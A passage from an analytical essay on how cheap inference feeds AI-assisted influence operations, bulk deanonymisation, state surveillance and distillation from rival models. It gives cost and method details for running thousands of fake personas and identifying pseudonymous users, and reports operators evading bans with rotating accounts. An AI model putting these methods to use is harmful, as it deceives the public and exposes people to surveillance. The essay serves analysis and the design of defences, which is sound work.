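Two of the operations that reached the widest audiences relied on a few convincing identities. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed at foreign news sites. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts that both campaigns used.

The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, through an invented director called Mia Clark. They hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know who they were working for. These employees wrote most of the centre's material themselves, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and for scripts of fake audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia, they released a clip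 in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny this, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (CyberScoop, 2026).

The Iranian operators invented at least seven journalists and offered articles about the war between the United States and Iran to small and medium-sized publications. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and to write pitches to editors and batches of social media comments. The comments got few likes, views or replies, and the articles often got little visible reaction, though one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

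This is the closest thing to a fair comparison of the two methods, because the same people tried both with the same model. Getting articles past editors gave them an audience that posting in bulk did not. It also took very little computation, since they placed nearly 100 articles in fifteen months, and one instance could easily write fewer than two a week. OpenAI wrote that the two campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and that AI made parts of the work easier.

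Larger automated networks exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude. It rates their reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content that stays within a single community on one platform, to six. OpenAI also rates operations from one to six. The table combines six of Anthropic's cases with OpenAI's two. The companies rated operations separately, so small differences between their ratings mean little.

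| Operation | Size | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Political comments in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| Fake local news sites run by a French advertising agency | 8,913 articles, about 70 sites, over 300 accounts | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 accounts | 2 |
| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 accounts | 3 |
| Invented news for rural Bangladesh | At least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines | 3 |
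| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | 4 |
| Iranian false journalists | Seven personas, nearly 100 articles | 4 |
| Russian-run research centre | One invented director, hired local staff | 5 |

The operations with the most accounts did not reach the most people. The operations rated highest had a radio station, real publications or a staffed institute. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the same pattern when it compared the campaigns its banned users had described.

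None of the networks came close to a limit on computation. The French agency's 8,913 articles appeared in about 20 languages, and the system often rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. If each article took 1,000 tokens, a model generating 50 tokens a second could have written them all, one at a time, in about two days. One man in Bangladesh ran his operation with a short program that requested stories in fixed batches.

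Some customers want artificial views, which can be delivered without changing any real person's mind. The Malaysian platform's software let the operator set how many a target should get, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The software also aged each account before use and regularly changed the account's internet address.

These operations were mostly production lines directed by people rather than swarms that adapt by themselves. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) proposes treating the difference as a matter of degree and looking for signs of human control, such as edited messages and shared templates. By that standard, the closest to a swarm is an operation that Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement. Its members shared an AI agent that had lasting memory files and kept producing content without someone directing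 each session, though a committee still approved the work. The agent read about 8,400 posts by a real activist to copy his style, then talked to his contacts from a copy of his account.

The ratings are low partly because of how investigators found these operations. Anthropic sees a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, and it banned several before they could build an audience. Neither company can see a network that runs on an open-weight model. *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (Axios, 2025) reported on leaked documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy used generative AI for operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a study by the network analysis company Graphika, the documents describe a system that profiles users and writes messages to suit them. Graphika had not seen convincing evidence of such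 a campaign in operation. This lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for most kinds of crime, because a well-run swarm would look like ordinary users.

### More propaganda and more persuasive propaganda

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models in September 2023. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. The researchers showed readers articles from before and after, and the newer ones were about as persuasive as the older ones.

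The site therefore published more articles, which were on average no more or less persuasive than before. The study can't show how many people the extra articles reached. The timing of the site's switch to AI also wasn't randomly assigned, so other changes at the site may explain part of the increase in output.

In three experiments, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much conversations with AI changed people's political opinions. *Science* published the results in 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Almost 77,000 people in Britain gave their opinions before and after discussing political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. The researchers varied the model, its instructions, its further training and what it knew about the person to compare the effect of each.

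Further training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Making the model larger helped less, adding about 1.6 percentage points of opinion change for each tenfold increase in training compute. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on average. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

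These results weaken the case for trying to prevent mass persuasion by restricting the best models. With the right further training, a small open-weight Llama model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The method generated several candidate replies at each turn and had a second model choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This is repeated sampling with a learned verifier, and the verifier was good enough to help, unlike the reward models in Brown's mathematics experiment.

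The results also weaken one part of the swarm argument, because tailored messages had little effect. Tailoring may still help a persona get accepted in a community, but the experiments did not test this. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52% more than a short written message did, but participants were paid to talk for several minutes. A persona on a social network first has to find someone willing to do that.

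Several of the researchers who had warned of swarms later built a way to test whole groups of personas. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social network with up to 100,000 agents. Most are "civilians", which have personalities and follow one another. Others are operators, which post and comment according to a hidden plan. A manager that never appears on the network monitors the results and adjusts the plan as the campaign goes through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation.

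A post counts only if a civilian encounters it. A language model then assesses the post, and a fixed rule determines how far, if at all, the civilian's opinion moves. The researchers run the same simulation again without operators and calculate

lift = movement towards the campaign's goal with operators − movement without them.

The simulated campaigns measurably shifted opinion. But Olejnik and colleagues chose the rule that turns exposure into a change of opinion, and they acknowledge that the shift is therefore not evidence of how easily real people change their minds. The simulation is better suited to questions about exposure, such as whether adding personas matters more than placing them where many civilians will see them.

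### What 10,000 personas would cost

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 personas that each post 20 times a day, for a total of 200,000 posts. For each post, the model reads 2,900 tokens of biography, instructions and discussion, and writes 100. That makes 600 million tokens a day, or 18 billion a month.

An operator can run ten thousand personas with far fewer instances. Writing their posts takes 20 million tokens a day, or about 230 a second, which five streams can produce at 50 tokens a second each. Reading takes more, about 6,700 tokens a second. At the speeds DeepSeek achieves in service, this workload would take less than the capacity of two GPUs, although a large model needs more than two just to hold its weights.

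The table compares the cost of generating text with the other monthly costs. The token prices are for the smallest model in Fort's first test and for Claude Opus 4.6 in AISI's long attacks. The other prices are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a small open-weight model | $0.11 per million tokens | $2,000 |
| Or text from Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.85 per million tokens | $15,300 |
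| New accounts to replace banned ones | 2,000 at $2 each, with a phone number | $4,000 |
| Separate internet addresses | 10,000 at $2 each | $20,000 |
| Staff | Five people at $4,000 each | $20,000 |

Text makes up about 4% of the total cost with the small model and about 26% with Opus. The Opus price is based on long runs in which the model keeps rereading the same history, and sellers charge less for repeated text. Short posts written with Opus might cost several times as much, making text the largest expense, so an operator would have good reason to use a cheaper model. The small model would probably be good enough for most comments, but perhaps not for months of conversation in a community whose members know each other well.

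The table leaves out the time it takes to build an audience, which extra chips can't shorten much. A new account has no followers, and one that gains thousands overnight looks suspicious. Suppose that after some months each persona has 20 real followers, and no two personas share any. The network then reaches at most 200,000 followers, however often it posts. That is about enough people for one of the message tests with a small difference between versions. An article on a Facebook page with 2 million followers reaches the same number if a tenth of them see it.

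### The sceptics' case and the reply to it

Sceptics argue that influence operations never lacked text. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI increases volume and improves translation but doesn't solve the main problem, which is getting content in front of people in a credible way. In 2026, OpenAI found a Russian operation that seems to have reached relatively few people despite its elaborate fake research website and copied academic work.

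Graphika's study of seven well-documented campaigns and several smaller ones supports this. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that AI had increased the campaigns' speed and scale, but that the content was often poor. One Russian-linked operation set up more than 200 websites in 2025 and sometimes left its instructions to the model in the published articles. Its posts got minimal engagement, though a French government agency considered the operation very visible. A Chinese network of at least 30 video channels got 120 million views, but Graphika found little sign that real viewers had responded.

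Demand for propaganda is also limited. Another Russian operation copied the websites of well-known newspapers, but its articles rarely attracted people outside communities that already supported the Kremlin. People who want such content can already find more than they have time to read, so a thousand more articles would mostly compete with one another. This would also explain why exposure to Russian content on Twitter in 2016 was concentrated among so few users.

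Models have improved since Graphika published its study in November 2025, which has probably weakened the point about quality. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can improve the quality of influence campaigns as well as increase their quantity, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion.

According to the swarm argument, however, no single post has to persuade anyone or find its own audience. Suppose 30 people comment on a local newspaper's article about a planned wind farm, 21 against it and 9 in favour. If 20 personas add supportive comments, support rises from 30% of the comments to 58%, and later readers see a false majority. The newspaper supplies the audience, so the personas don't need followers. A network that can post 200,000 times a day could do this to 10,000 discussions daily.

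This answers the objection about distribution better than the one about effects. People do take account of what others seem to think, but it doesn't follow that a false majority in the comments changes votes. It may only annoy readers. Platforms also decide which comments to show first, and the Iranian operators' comments went almost unnoticed. But likes and replies are a poor measure of this harm, because they don't count someone who sees twenty similar comments and keeps quiet about their own view.

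To settle how networks of AI personas affect people's beliefs, researchers would have to compare real communities with and without them, which is hard to do ethically. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* suggests comparing centrally run accounts, adaptive agents and mixed teams of people and AI, and measuring both what participants believe and whether they think a consensus exists.

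### Defences and their weaknesses

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look constantly for coordination between accounts instead of judging posts one by one. Anthropic spotted the French agency's network through such coordination, when its supposedly independent sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. But a careful operator can make coordination harder to spot by spreading the posts over several days.

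False alarms are also a problem for these detectors, as they are for software scans. If a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are personas, a detector that catches 90% of the personas and wrongly flags 0.1% of real users will report 9,000 personas and about 100,000 real people. Suspending every flagged account would silence about eleven real users for each persona. Real people sometimes coordinate too, for example in a protest movement, so coordination alone doesn't prove deceit. Outside researchers often can't check a platform's decisions because they don't have its data.

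The paper also proposes letting users run an "AI shield", a program on their own device that labels or hides suspicious posts. This avoids suspending anyone, but the shield would be only as accurate as its detector. Defensive agents could reply to false claims with accurate information, but if they posted too much, they would themselves drown out human voices.

Requiring proof that a person is behind each account would raise the price of accounts, which cost the operation more than the model does. If a usable account cost $50 instead of $2, replacing 2,000 a month would cost $100,000, while a tenfold rise in the price of the small model would add only $18,000. Schroeder and colleagues warn, however, that millions of people have no formal identity papers, that biometric checks threaten privacy and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Operators can also pay or persuade real people to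 post what a model writes. The paper therefore gives priority to regulating the companies that sell false engagement and whole campaigns, often very cheaply. The French agency and the Turkish company behind the Malaysian platform are such businesses, with names, bank accounts and customers that an investigator can trace.

Model developers can ban operators, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but this mostly just delays them. The man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn, and Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about a user who kept coming back. An operator can also move to an open-weight model. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that developers test how persuasive a model is before releasing it. Hackenburg's results make such a test less informative for open-weight models, because someone else can add the persuasive training after release.

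Warning the public about false personas may make people harder to fool, but it may also make them stop trusting real strangers. An operator who wants citizens to doubt everything can exploit that distrust.

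## Identifying and watching people by reading everything

A network of fake personas spends most of its tokens reading what people write, and the same kind of reading can reveal who the writers are. Someone who posts under a pseudonym may mention a city in one comment, a profession in another and an unusual hobby in a third. An investigator has long been able to combine such details to find the person's name, which is called deanonymisation. But this used to take hours, which protected most people because few were worth the effort.

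### How a language model finds a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this protection is left. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so the researchers knew their identities. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave a summary of each user's posts to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Of the names it gave, 90% were right. Each profile cost $1 to $4 to process.

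The researchers also tested the agent on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published redacted interviews with 125 scientists, 33 of whom talked about their past research. The agent named 11 of the 33, and the researchers judged nine to be correct.

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues matched accounts against a fixed list of candidates. A model first summarises what each person has revealed. Software then turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. With embeddings, comparing one person with tens of thousands of others takes little computation. A model reads the closest candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system ranks its matches by confidence and drops those below a cut-off. A stricter cut-off leaves fewer matches, but a larger share of them are correct.

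| Test | Candidates | Identified at 90% precision | Identified at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles matched to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Earlier and later halves of a Reddit user's comments | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| Reddit users' film opinions in different forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

The film test was the hardest because the system saw only opinions on films. At 90% precision, it identified 3.1% of users who had discussed only one film in both places, but 48.1% of those who had discussed ten or more. The other two results probably overstate the danger to careful people, because someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to stay anonymous, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would.

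### Better models or cheaper reading

The older method in the comparison comes from Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews in 2008. It scores two profiles by what they have in common and gives rare items more weight. On the LinkedIn test, an adapted version identified 0.1% of people at 90% precision. It could use only 332 fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages, which a language model had extracted from the Hacker News posts. Having a language model read the posts was therefore not enough without a better way to compare the information it extracted.

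The older method, classical matching, does much better on data that is already in neat rows, but agents can still beat it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix data and found that agents identified 79.2% of people in the version with the fewest clues, compared with 56.0% for classical matching.

In the newer method, embeddings alone identified 26.3% of the LinkedIn users at 90% precision but only 4.4% at 99%. When GPT-5.2 checked the selected matches with little reasoning, those shares rose to 55.0% and 36.0%. Longer reasoning made no real difference at 90% precision but raised the share identified at 99% to 45.1%, so the extra inference helped mainly to avoid mistakes.

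The study only roughly tests whether many runs of a weaker model could replace a stronger one. The repeated runs improved on a simple similarity score but did not match the stronger model's confidence scores. On the film data, the researchers replaced GPT-5.2's confidence scores with a ranking from 15 rounds of comparisons by the smaller GPT-5-mini, and the share identified at 99% precision fell from about 3% to 0.7%. On the Reddit histories, the same kind of ranking raised the share from 20.3% with the similarity score to 38.4%.

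By the autumn, open-weight models were good enough to identify people. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 model set-ups on 822 invented interviews, each based on a real person with a public web page. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47.0 to 48.3% of cases, and two of those five used open-weight models. Keeping the best closed models from a stalker or a police state would therefore give little protection. One run per person was enough, so running extra copies mainly makes it possible to identify more people.

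### The dispute over mass domestic surveillance

Governments have more reason than most to identify people in bulk, and more records to do it with. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed four leading AI companies to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The military already used Anthropic's Claude models, but the company refused to allow them to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

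In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported lawful foreign intelligence work but argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

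Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell had already denied that the military wanted to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal (ClickOrlando, 2026). He also said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

Both sides rejected mass surveillance but apparently meant different things by it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's lead AI negotiator, complained that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people" with its system, according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon does not explicitly prohibit collecting such information.

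In March the department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred the military and its contractors from using Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws. In August a California judge called the label "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The majority noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested, and left it to the president and the secretary to weigh the risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

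The appeals court had to decide whether the department could exclude a supplier, so its ruling doesn't settle how much AI surveillance the law allows. The Pentagon has a point that a company's contract is a poor way to settle that question, because another supplier can accept the work and, judging by Wen and Li's test, an open-weight model would do it about as well. But a promise to stay within the law doesn't protect people from surveillance that the law allows.

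### Lawful records and what happens when someone combines them

ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a court filing by two civil liberties groups that supported Anthropic, contains the fullest version of the company's legal argument. US agencies buy phone locations and browsing records from commercial brokers. The Defense Intelligence Agency has kept American phone locations in a separate database, which its staff may search with internal approval. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena when the government demands certain data from communications companies, but it doesn't cover purchases from brokers.

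The constitutional protection is also uncertain. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for some records they share with a business. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the court required a warrant for seven days of a person's phone location history, partly because the government could compile detailed records so easily. Defence agencies argue that the ruling does not apply to data anyone can buy.

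The law therefore mostly regulates how an agency gets each record, and regulates much less what it may learn by combining them. That gap mattered less when a person had to spend time combining the records. The argument is that AI removes this limit on time, and so gives the government a power that no legislature decided to grant.

The argument is strongest for free text and for records in different formats. Bulk surveillance is older than language models. Press reports in 2013 described the National Security Agency collecting nearly 5 billion phone location records a day, and ordinary software can search records like those. But it can't read a thousand comments, work out that the writer is a nurse with a sick child, and connect that to a phone that is at a certain address every night. By the time of *Carpenter* in 2018, judges had begun to consider how easily records can be compiled, so the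 claim that the law did not foresee this power fits the 1986 statute better than that ruling.

### The cost of reading a city or a country

Suppose a person has written 1,000 public posts of 75 words each, or about 100,000 tokens. The table uses the price of the smallest model in Fort's first test, $0.11 per million tokens, and the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid for an agent to search for one person. For comparison, suppose a human investigator needs four hours at $50 an hour.

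| | One person | City of 1 million | Country of 340 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to read | 100,000 | 100 billion | 34 trillion |
| Reading with a small model | 1 cent | $11,000 | $3.7 million |
| Agent that searches for a name | $1–4 | $1–4 million | $340 million–1.4 billion |
| Human investigator | $200 | $200 million | $68 billion |

Investigating a whole country by hand would take 680,000 people a year, more than any government could spare. At the speed DeepSeek's model reads in service, 1,000 GPUs could read the same posts in about 14 weeks. Keeping watch afterwards costs even less. If everyone writes three posts a day, reading all the new ones costs about $11,000 a day for the whole country.

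These figures are rough. Most people write far less in public than the figures assume, and nobody has tested whether such a small model reads well enough for this. Lermen and colleagues used larger models to write the summaries. But the agent's cost dates from early 2026, and token prices are falling. The expense would be unlikely to stop a large state even if reading cost a hundred times as much as in the table.

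### False matches in a large population

As the population grows, more people fit the same description. A combination of traits that one person in 100,000 has will probably single someone out in a town of 50,000, but it fits about ten people in a city of a million and 3,400 in a country of 340 million. Each additional trait that one in ten of those people shares cuts the number of matches by a factor of ten, so the system needs one more such trait for every tenfold increase in population.

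Lermen and colleagues found a steady decline of this kind. At 90% precision, the system identified 68.3% of the LinkedIn users from a pool of 1,000 candidates and 55.2% from a pool of 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million, though this goes far beyond the data. If a state ran the system on 100 million accounts and it identified 27% of them at the same precision, it would name 27 million people correctly and 3 million wrongly.

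Precision falls further if many of the accounts belong to people who aren't on the list at all. Let π be the share of accounts whose owner is on the list. Of these accounts, the system matches a share T correctly and a share F wrongly. It also gives a wrong name to a share G of all the other accounts. Then

precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)G).

Suppose a system correctly names 45% of the account owners who are on its list of candidates, and gives a wrong name for 0.45% of accounts, whether or not the owner is on the list. That 0.45% is roughly the error rate in the LinkedIn test at 99% precision. If every owner is on the list, 99% of the names the system gives are right. If one owner in 100 is on the list, half are right, and if one in 10,000 is, 1% are.

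A stricter cut-off can offset this. Lermen and colleagues estimate that on the Reddit histories, the system could still identify about 9% of the matchable users at 90% precision when only one account in 10,000 had a match. To do so, it would have to wrongly name no more than about one in a million accounts without a match, and the test had only 5,000 such accounts. The system must have named none of them at the strictest cut-off, but that result is also compatible with a true error rate of 0.06%. At that rate, the system would give about 67 wrong names for every right one.

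An investigator interested in one person can check the answer before acting on it, but a state with 30 million answers can check only a few, for example by obtaining a legal order for the platform's records. Errors in face recognition, an older technology, have already done harm. The ACLU and CDT count at least 12 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after relying on false matches. A government that wants to intimidate its critics may not care much about some false matches.

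### Records that more compute can't supply

AI can easily read large numbers of records, but the records have to exist and be accessible. In Wen and Li's tests, the models named the right person more than 88% of the time when that person appeared in the search results. Finding the page was usually the hard part. Across 1,250 real interviews from Anthropic's collection, Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches (3.4%), though without an answer key they may have missed some. More runs can try other searches, but they won't help identify someone who has left almost nothing online.

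In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, a summary of the study, Lermen considers restricting access to data the most effective short-term defence. Platforms can limit how fast anyone downloads users' posts and block bulk exports. Getting models to refuse is harder, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking, and users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. Wen and Li found that telling models to protect privacy cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6% on a selected sample. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it.

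Limits on downloading do little against an agency that can buy the data or demand it. Such an agency needs a warrant to get a week of location history from a phone company, and legal process for much of what communications companies hold. But Defence Department rules let its intelligence staff deliberately collect public information about Americans if they reasonably believe it necessary for their work, and the rules count anything for sale as public. Courts seldom test such rules, because people rarely learn that an agency has watched them. For nearly a decade, the government secretly interpreted a law on records "relevant" to an investigation as covering records of virtually every American phone call.

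Requiring agencies to get a warrant before buying location and browsing records would directly limit their access to this data. The requirement would apply whichever model an agency used, while Anthropic's refusal affects only Claude.

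## Turning inference into better models: synthetic data and distillation

In the cases so far, people used a model's output directly, as a bug report, a post or a name. A developer can also train a model on the output. Text that a model writes for this purpose is called synthetic data. Someone who can't afford to train a frontier model may still be able to improve a smaller one by running models many times and training it on what they write.

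### Generate, filter, train, repeat

The usual method needs a model, a large set of tasks and a verifier. It has four steps:

1. The model makes many attempts at each task.
2. The verifier checks the attempts, and the developer keeps those that pass.
3. The developer trains the model on these, which makes similar attempts more likely.
4. The improved model starts again, with harder tasks once the old ones have become too easy.

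The loop makes the temporary gain from repeated attempts permanent. A model that needs about 100 attempts to solve a problem may, after training on many correct solutions found this way, solve similar problems on the first try.

If the chance of success is p, each accepted solution takes 1/p attempts on average. Suppose an attempt uses 20,000 tokens, at the small-model price of $0.11 per million. If p is 1%, a solution costs 22 cents and 100,000 solutions cost $22,000. If p is 0.01%, 100,000 solutions cost $2.2 million. If the model never succeeds, the loop produces no training data.

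Many developers now use reinforcement learning for the third step, which also learns from failed attempts. In a common version, the software compares a group of attempts at the same task and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. A group in which every attempt gets the same score teaches the model nothing. The chance that a group of k attempts contains both successes and failures is

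1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both a success and a failure is almost 100% when p is 0.5, 15% when p is 0.01 or 0.99, and 1.6% when p is 0.001. Developers therefore need a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and they have to keep finding new ones as the model improves.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-known success of such a loop is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind described in 2017. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's essay, explains how it worked. A neural network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose in a given position and who would win. During a game, a search program called the network thousands of times to examine possible moves and replies. The network with search played much better than the network alone,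 but each move took far more computation.

DeepMind had the network play 25,000 games against itself, using search to choose its moves. It then trained the network to predict, without searching, the moves the search had favoured and the winner of each game. The improved network guided a better search, which produced better games to train on. Within 72 hours the program could beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to none. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network stopped getting better at predicting its own search.

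Go players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. With search, the final program was rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it was rated 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The 2,130-point gap between playing with and without search corresponds to odds of roughly 200,000 to one. The loop had therefore trained the network to about a professional's level, but the program still needed a lot of inference in every game to play at a superhuman level.

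Go is unusually well suited to this. The rules determine who has won, so checking the result takes almost no computation, and the program can generate as many new games as needed. Few other tasks have both advantages.

### The loop in language models

Developers turned to synthetic data partly because good human-written text was running short. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* cites court documents in which Meta's Llama 3 team called a pirated library of books essential for matching the best models. The web still held about 30 times as many tokens as a GPT-4-class model trains on, so only high-quality text was scarce. A model can help by writing new text or by grading existing documents so that developers can discard the worst.

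Mathematics and programming come closest to Go, because software can check many of the answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 by reinforcement learning, using simple automatic checks of the answers and no human-written solutions. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's success rate with a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then used a later version of the model to generate about 600,000 filtered reasoning examples for further training.

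Other developers have published less. Ord cites reports that OpenAI used many runs of its o1 model to produce training data for o3. He also cites reports that xAI used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He sees no clear sign that Grok 4 gained much from the reinforcement learning, and suggests that the method is very inefficient at this scale. One likely reason is that in pretraining the model gets a correction for every token, whereas a pass-or-fail check gives one result for an attempt that may be tens of thousands of tokens long.

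Ord also considers whether language models could improve as AlphaGo Zero did, with each generation learning to do quickly what the previous one could do only by reasoning at length. He thinks this might speed up progress considerably, but it might also level off after a few rounds or need too much engineering.

### Generating attempts on scattered chips

Pretraining normally requires combining corrections at every step, which is slow over ordinary connections. For a model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 64 gigabytes and would take about 14 minutes to send at 600 megabits a second. A cluster with fast internal links finishes a step in seconds.

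Machines that only generate attempts can use the slow connection. They need a new copy of the weights from time to time, but can keep working with the old copy while the new one arrives. They send back only text, and a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each come to about 40 megabytes, which takes less than a second to send.

Generating attempts can also be most of the work. With N parameters, a token takes about 2N operations to produce and 6N to train on. If the developer trains on a fraction f of the generated tokens, generation accounts for this share of the operations:

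2N / (2N + 6Nf) = 1 / (1 + 3f).

Generating the text takes 25% of the combined computation for generation and training if the developer trains on everything, 77% if it keeps one token in ten, and 97% if it keeps one in a hundred. Generation's share of chip time is even higher, because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

The start-up Prime Intellect has tried both kinds of work on scattered machines. For *INTELLECT-1* (2024), it pretrained a model of 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents that exchanged compressed corrections only about once every hundred steps. This showed on a small scale that pretraining can also be spread out. DeepSeek-V3 took about 55 times as much computation, by the 6ND formula.

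*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used outside contributors' machines to generate attempts at mathematics and programming problems, and a central group of chips to do the training. Contributors could have cheated by running a model that needed less computing power, so the system checked that the attempts came from the correct model. The researchers also found that attempts from a version of the model a few training steps out of date worked about as well as attempts from the current one.

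The method worked, but the model hardly improved. It solved 78.8% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 76.6% for QwQ-32B, the open-weight Alibaba model it started from. It also became slightly worse at following instructions. Almost all of its ability came from Alibaba's training. For its larger *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Prime Intellect again started from a Chinese open-weight model, but used 512 GPUs in one cluster. Scattered chips can generate training data, but no result here suggests that they can replace the training that made the starting model.

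### The distillation dispute

A developer can use a better model than its own to generate training examples. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher) is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,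 MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how useful they were. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against written criteria, which makes Claude a verifier for tasks that have no automatic check. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and a student model can learn more from that reasoning than from the answers alone.

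The reported numbers then grew. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic (2026) reported on campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave figures for five. These figures cover periods of different lengths, so the table's last column gives daily averages.

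| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

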